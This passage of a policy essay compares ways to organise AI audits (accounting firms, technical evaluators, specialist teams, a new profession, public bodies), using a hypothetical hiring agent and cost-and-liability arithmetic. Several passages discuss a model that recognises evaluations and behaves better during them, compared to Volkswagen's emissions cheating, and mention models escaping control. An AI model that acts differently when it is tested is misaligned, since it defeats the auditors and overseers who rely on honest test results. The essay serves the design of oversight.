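| Better behaviour in tests | No | By luck | Directly | By luck | No | No |

Several of these entries are debatable. An industrial psychologist would usually calculate selection rates, but a sociologist who interviews applicants might hear only complaints. Data scientists and model evaluators share a column, though someone who calculates impact ratios every week may never have checked whether a model detects that it is being evaluated.

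The choice of which faults to plant determines which occupations look useful. A list with five security holes would favour security testers, so the table cannot show how much of the work each occupation should get. Groves and colleagues wrote in 2025 that there was an "absence of definitive evidence" about which assurance activities work and under what conditions. Researchers could gather some by giving teams from different occupations the same system with the same planted faults and comparing their reports.

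### Faults that only make sense together

Suppose 10% of the men and 40% of the women have had a career break. The agent selects 33% of applicants without a break and 3% of those with one, whatever their sex. It then selects 30% of the men and 21% of the women, so the reward for unbroken employment accounts for the whole gap.

A data scientist who saw only the gap between the two rates might suggest adjusting the scores until the rates matched, which would leave able people with career breaks at the bottom of the list. A psychologist would know from the score alone that it measured the wrong thing, but not how many women had missed out on jobs because of it. Together, they could stop the score from rewarding unbroken employment, which should also close the gap.

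The model tends to recognise tests, which casts doubt on other people's results. Suppose it recognised 160 of the security tester's 200 attempts as tests and resisted them all. The six successes would then have come from the other 40 attempts, and a real applicant's trick would work 15% of the time instead of 3%. The data scientist's selection rates would still be correct if they came from records of real use, and so would the accountant's count of approvals.

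Groves and colleagues cite a deliberate case of the same fault. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and made the cars perform better during it. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads. An evaluator can similarly compare the model's behaviour in obvious tests with its behaviour on copies of real applications.

The hiring company could not fix this fault because it is in the frontier developer's model. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on such a model is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the model. So even the best team at the hiring company would depend on another team's work at the developer.

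### When the worst outcome is a catastrophe

The hiring agent's faults could keep people from getting jobs, but none could kill thousands of people. When an AI system's faults could kill that many, counting the faults found is a poor way to choose auditors, because one missed fault may outweigh all the others.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a company has omitted a legal notice, an omission that would cost $1 million. A lawyer who raises the chance of finding this from 20% to 90% prevents an expected loss of $350,000. Suppose there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that the company's model would help someone cause $100 billion of damage. An evaluator who raises the chance of finding that from 20% to only 30% prevents an expected loss of $10 million.

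Although the lawyer is much better at finding the fault, the evaluator is worth nearly 30 times as much. Nobody knows the real probability of such a catastrophe, but in this example the evaluator would still be worth more if the probability were one in 25,000.

Model evaluators and security testers are therefore most important when the danger is catastrophic, because they look for dangerous abilities, ways around the safeguards and ways to steal the model. Safety engineers are nearly as important, because a developer needs a way to stop a model that escapes control, just as the hiring agent needed a fallback for when its model failed.

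Accountants keep an important but narrower job. They would have to match every training run to its approval, because an unapproved run could be the start of an accident, unlike an unapproved update to a hiring agent, which is usually a lapse.

Impact ratios and notices to applicants matter less in safety audits, but social scientists' questions about measurement still matter as much. Counting only false statements is a poor way to measure deception, just as counting years of unbroken employment is a poor way to measure an applicant's suitability for a job.

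The timing of the work also differs. An auditor can study a hiring tool's records after employers have used it for a year. But a developer's own staff may be the first to use a dangerous model, so an evaluator may have to examine it before anyone inside the company can use it freely.

### Five settlements and the cost of a wrong opinion

Occupations could settle who does this work in at least five ways.

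| Who runs the audit | Finding faults | Access | Independence | Liability for a wrong opinion | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An accounting firm that hires experts | Good on controls, otherwise depends on the experts | Whatever the law or contract allows | Strict personal rules, but the client pays | Licence, assets and insurance | Standard wording, easy to compare |
| Technical evaluators | Good on model behaviour, weaker on records | Deep, but the developer can end it | Some refuse fees, but few have binding rules | Mainly reputation | Detailed, with redactions |
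| Specialists under one signatory | Broadest | Different for each part | Depends on who appoints them | Each for their part, the signatory for the whole | Separate conclusions in one report |
| A single new profession | Consistent, with shared blind spots | Still needs a law or contract | One code for everyone | A licence, if the law creates one | One format |
| A public body | Depends on whom it can recruit | Legal power to demand it | No client, but political pressure | Usually hard to sue | Up to the law, with some state secrecy |

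Liability can make an auditor careful about a hiring agent, where damages might reach a few million dollars. It does much less to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose extra tests cost $2 million and reduce the chance of missing a $100 billion catastrophe by one in 1,000. The tests are worth $100 million to the public. An audit firm with $500 million in assets and insurance cannot lose more than that, so the tests are worth at most $500,000 to the firm, and it would save money by skipping them. For a non-profit with $20 million, they would be worth at most $20,000.

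Unlimited liability could also lead auditors who fear ruin to refuse the work or write opinions too guarded to be useful. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour, which would protect auditors from some legal claims if they acted in good faith and followed established best practice.

They add that the safe harbour must not create a liability gap, which could easily happen. A developer might use a clean audit as evidence that it had taken reasonable care. If an auditor who missed a fault was also legally protected, an injured person might have nobody to sue.

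### Accounting firms lead and hire experts

The best argument for accountants is that a licensed person signs the opinion. That person may work for a firm large enough to audit several developers at once, as the biggest firms did with online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. Developers would know roughly what to expect, because companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors under controlled terms, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

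In the hiring example, an accountant would treat 4 missing approvals out of 25 as a rough estimate. The true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 36%, so the accountant would ask for more records before deciding how serious the problem was.

The difficulty is that accountants may leave out findings they cannot judge. Griffith found that financial auditors tended to make valuation specialists' work conform to their own views. A model evaluator might report that the hiring agent's model can detect when it is being tested. An accountant who saw that every control had worked, but not why this finding mattered, could leave it out.

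Suppose the audit employs specialists from all six columns of the table, and each has an 80% chance of finding any given fault in their own field. Together they find 5.6 of the seven faults on average. If the accountant in charge reports everything the accountants find but only 70% of what the others find, the report contains about 4.2. The 70% is invented, since a rate can't be estimated from Griffith's interviews, but any such filtering wastes some of the money the client spent on experts.

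A law requiring the report to include each specialist's conclusion in their own words could prevent much of that loss, because the accountant could dispute a finding but not remove it. The rule would not help if specialists toned down their findings to win the next contract.

Desai worries that the developer might apply similar pressure after an evaluator finds a serious vulnerability, by disputing the finding or trying to narrow the evaluation's scope. A specialist hired by an accounting firm could face pressure from both the firm and the developer.

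### Technical evaluators lead

Evaluators would be better able to understand the most dangerous findings and to choose the tests that produce them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own metrics and criteria instead of only validating the company's choices. To do this well, auditors have to know how a metric can mislead. An evaluator in charge of the hiring audit would see immediately that the security tester's 3% is unreliable if the model recognises tests.

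Their independence is more doubtful. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR would probably have to withdraw if the rules for accountants applied to it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges also thinks the free model access METR accepts from developers is worth millions of dollars.

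SE Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through a programme at the research organisation RAND, to a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges admits having no proof that this money was meant for METR. The most practical objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access.

The essay is a polemic from September 2026, and it goes too far in concluding that METR cannot be a meaningful check. Two months later, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed a warning threshold that, according to the company's August report, they had not quite reached. But one unwelcome finding does not prove that friendships never soften a report, and outsiders cannot tell whether they do.

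Evaluators could answer much of this criticism by adopting accountants' rules on personal and financial ties. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly, which would let accountants check the evaluators' independence without controlling their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues propose a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and audit work, in either direction. For now, few people have the necessary skills and many of them have worked for a developer, so such a rule would shrink an already small pool of auditors.

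Gyges also considers METR far too small, with about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half people for 11 weeks to answer one main question. Brundage and colleagues list four kinds of risk for auditors to cover: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. If assessing each risk took as much work at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord, one round would occupy about 15 people for a year, and quarterly rounds would need about 60. METR could not do that alone, but a handful of similar organisations might.

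A large company can supply more people, but it may have closer commercial ties to the developer. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead a team to red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building this capacity over five years. Accenture also helps other businesses deploy AI, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with a leading developer. Anthropic acknowledges that independent evaluation has no settled funding system.

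Evaluators may be no better than accountants at listening to colleagues. An evaluator who thinks the model is safe might easily dismiss four missing approvals as a paperwork problem. If an evaluator led the hiring audit and reported all of their own findings but only 70% of the other specialists', the audit would report about 4.4 of the seven faults, barely more than with an accountant in charge.

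Technical evaluators are better placed to publish findings because they are used to explaining uncertain results at length. Accountants' standard wording makes reports easier to compare, but it has no obvious place for a warning that the model may detect when it is being tested.

### Specialists divide the work and one person signs

Under a divided audit, accountants could examine the company's controls while evaluators and security testers examined the model. Safety engineers would look at how the whole system fails. Data scientists, lawyers and psychologists would examine the hiring tool. Each group would publish and sign its own conclusion, and one signatory would be responsible for the whole audit, including anything nobody had examined. If no group could remove another's findings, all 5.6 faults would reach the reader.

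This comes close to what practitioners told Groves and colleagues, who interviewed 15 people for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit. The practitioners generally preferred a team of people with deep knowledge of different fields to generalists with a little knowledge of each. The expertise needed depends on the claim and the evidence, and a narrow team may discover too late that it lacks some of it.

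One interviewee with a background in auditing argued for social science by saying, "You cannot code for a world you don't understand." Groves and colleagues give the example of a sociologist who can design a better fairness test for a system that allocates homes because they know how bias develops in housing markets. These are informed opinions, but the researchers did not compare the results of mixed teams with those of generalists.

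The parts of an audit also go out of date at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues propose periodic reviews of slow-changing matters such as governance, new reviews after a release or serious incident, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Each conclusion would state the conditions under which it remained valid. In the hiring example, a new model could invalidate the evaluators' conclusion overnight, while the accountants' conclusion about the approval process would still hold.

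Dividing the work risks leaving some faults unchecked. The data scientist and the psychologist may each assume that the other is investigating the career breaks. Six groups form 15 possible pairs, any of which could have the same misunderstanding. Groves and colleagues warn that such teams do not automatically work well together. A lawyer may need to explain a doctrine to a programmer, who then has to turn it into a measurement without changing its meaning.

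Preventing this would be the signatory's main job. The team could keep one list of hazards and assign each to a named person, or build a safety case in which each claim has someone responsible for it. The signatory would have to notice when the team lacked an expert it needed, but would not need to be the best tester. An industrial psychologist might do this well for a hiring tool. For a frontier model, the signatory would need to know enough about evaluations to recognise a weak one.

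Practitioners are unlikely to agree on who should choose the signatory. Several of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed suggested that their own organisations were best placed to develop standards, and many said the same about certification. If one occupation controlled the qualifications for signatories, it could subordinate the others, which the division of labour was meant to prevent. Testing candidates on systems with planted faults would be fairer than reserving the role for holders of one existing licence, as long as no single occupation chose the faults.

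Cost is harder to solve, because a small vendor cannot pay six kinds of specialist to examine every update. The signatory would have to leave some parts out and tell readers which ones. A frontier developer has no such excuse, since even a large audit team costs little compared with training its models.

### A single new profession

A new profession of AI auditors would give its members the same basic training, code of conduct and disciplinary body. They would all know how to sample approvals and how to get a model's best performance, so lawyers and programmers would misunderstand each other less. Clients could check whether an auditor was a member, and a member who signed a careless report could lose the right to practise.

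However, people with the same training tend to miss the same problems, so a second opinion from the same profession would be worth less than one from a different field.

Training might also become obsolete quickly. One practitioner told Groves and colleagues that methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. If this one person's estimate is roughly right, an auditor who qualified by testing chatbots would have to relearn most of the job to test agents.

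Experienced evaluators may see little reason to take the exam. Groves and colleagues note that a certificate could then become a sign that its holder lacks practical experience.

A more flexible version would avoid some of these problems. Groves and colleagues recommend certification in modular tracks, and Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certificates with endorsements for specialities. All members could learn the same rules on independence, evidence and reporting, then qualify separately in bias testing, security or dangerous capabilities. Endorsements could expire after a year or two.

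At that point the profession would look much like a group of specialists with a common code. Its members would be easier to discipline than today's evaluators, and membership could make it harder for a developer to replace an auditor with a less scrupulous one. But auditors would still need a legal right to see a company's files, which a licence does not give them. The profession would also take years to build, and Illinois will require its first audits in 2028.

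### Public bodies test or appoint the auditors

A government can give its own evaluators a right to enter, and the government doesn't depend on the developer for next year's fee. Brundage and colleagues report that tests by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety issues that developers fixed before release. This doesn't show how many issues the testers missed, or whether private evaluators would have found the same ones.

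In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for laws that would give outsiders a much larger role. His five principles for legislation include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Government agencies, third parties they license, or both would have to test frontier models for risks related to biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

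Companies would also have to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Every frontier developer would have to give embedded evaluators "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices and risk controls. The government could block a release, or even internal training and use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

Amodei's proposal is more credible in one respect because the rules would bind the company he leads, but a large developer can also afford them more easily than a new competitor can. His main argument does not depend on trusting Anthropic. According to Stanton, he wrote that a single company's defection could put the public at risk even if all the others operated safely. Voluntary access for METR cannot solve that problem, because the company with the most to hide can refuse.

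The list of risks is also much narrower than the one Brundage and colleagues use, and would leave the hiring agent's unequal selection rates, missing notice and invalid score to other laws.

"Employee-like access" would need a definition, because many employees can see only their own projects. An evaluator who shared an office with employees for years might also start to think like a colleague. Anthropic says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. A law could let evaluators choose which meetings and records to examine, move them between companies, and have them report to the government as well as to the developer.

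False alarms would do more harm if auditors could block models. Suppose one model in 50 is too dangerous to release, and a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 16 dangerous ones and 49 safe ones, so about three-quarters of the blocked models would be safe.

If a second, independent test with the same error rates also had to flag a model before it was blocked, only two or three safe models would be blocked. But about seven dangerous models would get through instead of four. Temporarily blocking a model while a second team investigated would at least prevent its release before anyone had checked the alarm. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret.

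Doubts about government capacity are serious. Brundage and colleagues prefer a market of private auditors, for-profit and non-profit, partly because they do not want to rely entirely on governments for expertise and speed. Public testers can also face political pressure to approve a favoured company or obstruct an unpopular one. If one government team tested every model, its blind spots would affect every developer. The public would usually find it hard to sue the government over a wrong judgement.

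Brundage and colleagues propose public oversight of private auditors through a non-profit "auditor of auditors". It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies. The government would approve the non-profit's standards, and the non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Its inspectors could also examine evidence withheld from the public.

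Listed companies choose and pay their financial auditors, so copying this arrangement for AI would leave developers with influence over their auditors. A levy on developers could pay for audits while a public body chose the auditors.

Miles Brundage works at AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which promotes frontier auditing, so the paper's preference for private auditors warrants some caution. Amodei's wording allows public testing, licensed private testing or a mixture of the two.

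Neither plan has a clear path to becoming law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thought some Republicans might cooperate.

President Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A board that small could appoint auditors and read their reports, but it could not test frontier models itself.

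The most promising arrangement is to divide the audit among specialists and have a public body appoint whoever signs it. Specialists can look for the faults they know how to find, and public appointment prevents the developer from replacing an auditor who finds too many. For catastrophic risks, the signatory should be able to judge model evaluations, because missing a fault there would do the most harm. Accountants should still sign their own conclusion on the company's controls, and neither they nor the model evaluators should be able to edit the other group's conclusion.

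The public body would have to compete with developers for the same small pool of evaluators, and developers can offer shares as well as salaries. If it could not match their pay, it might have full legal authority to examine a model but too few people who knew what to look for.
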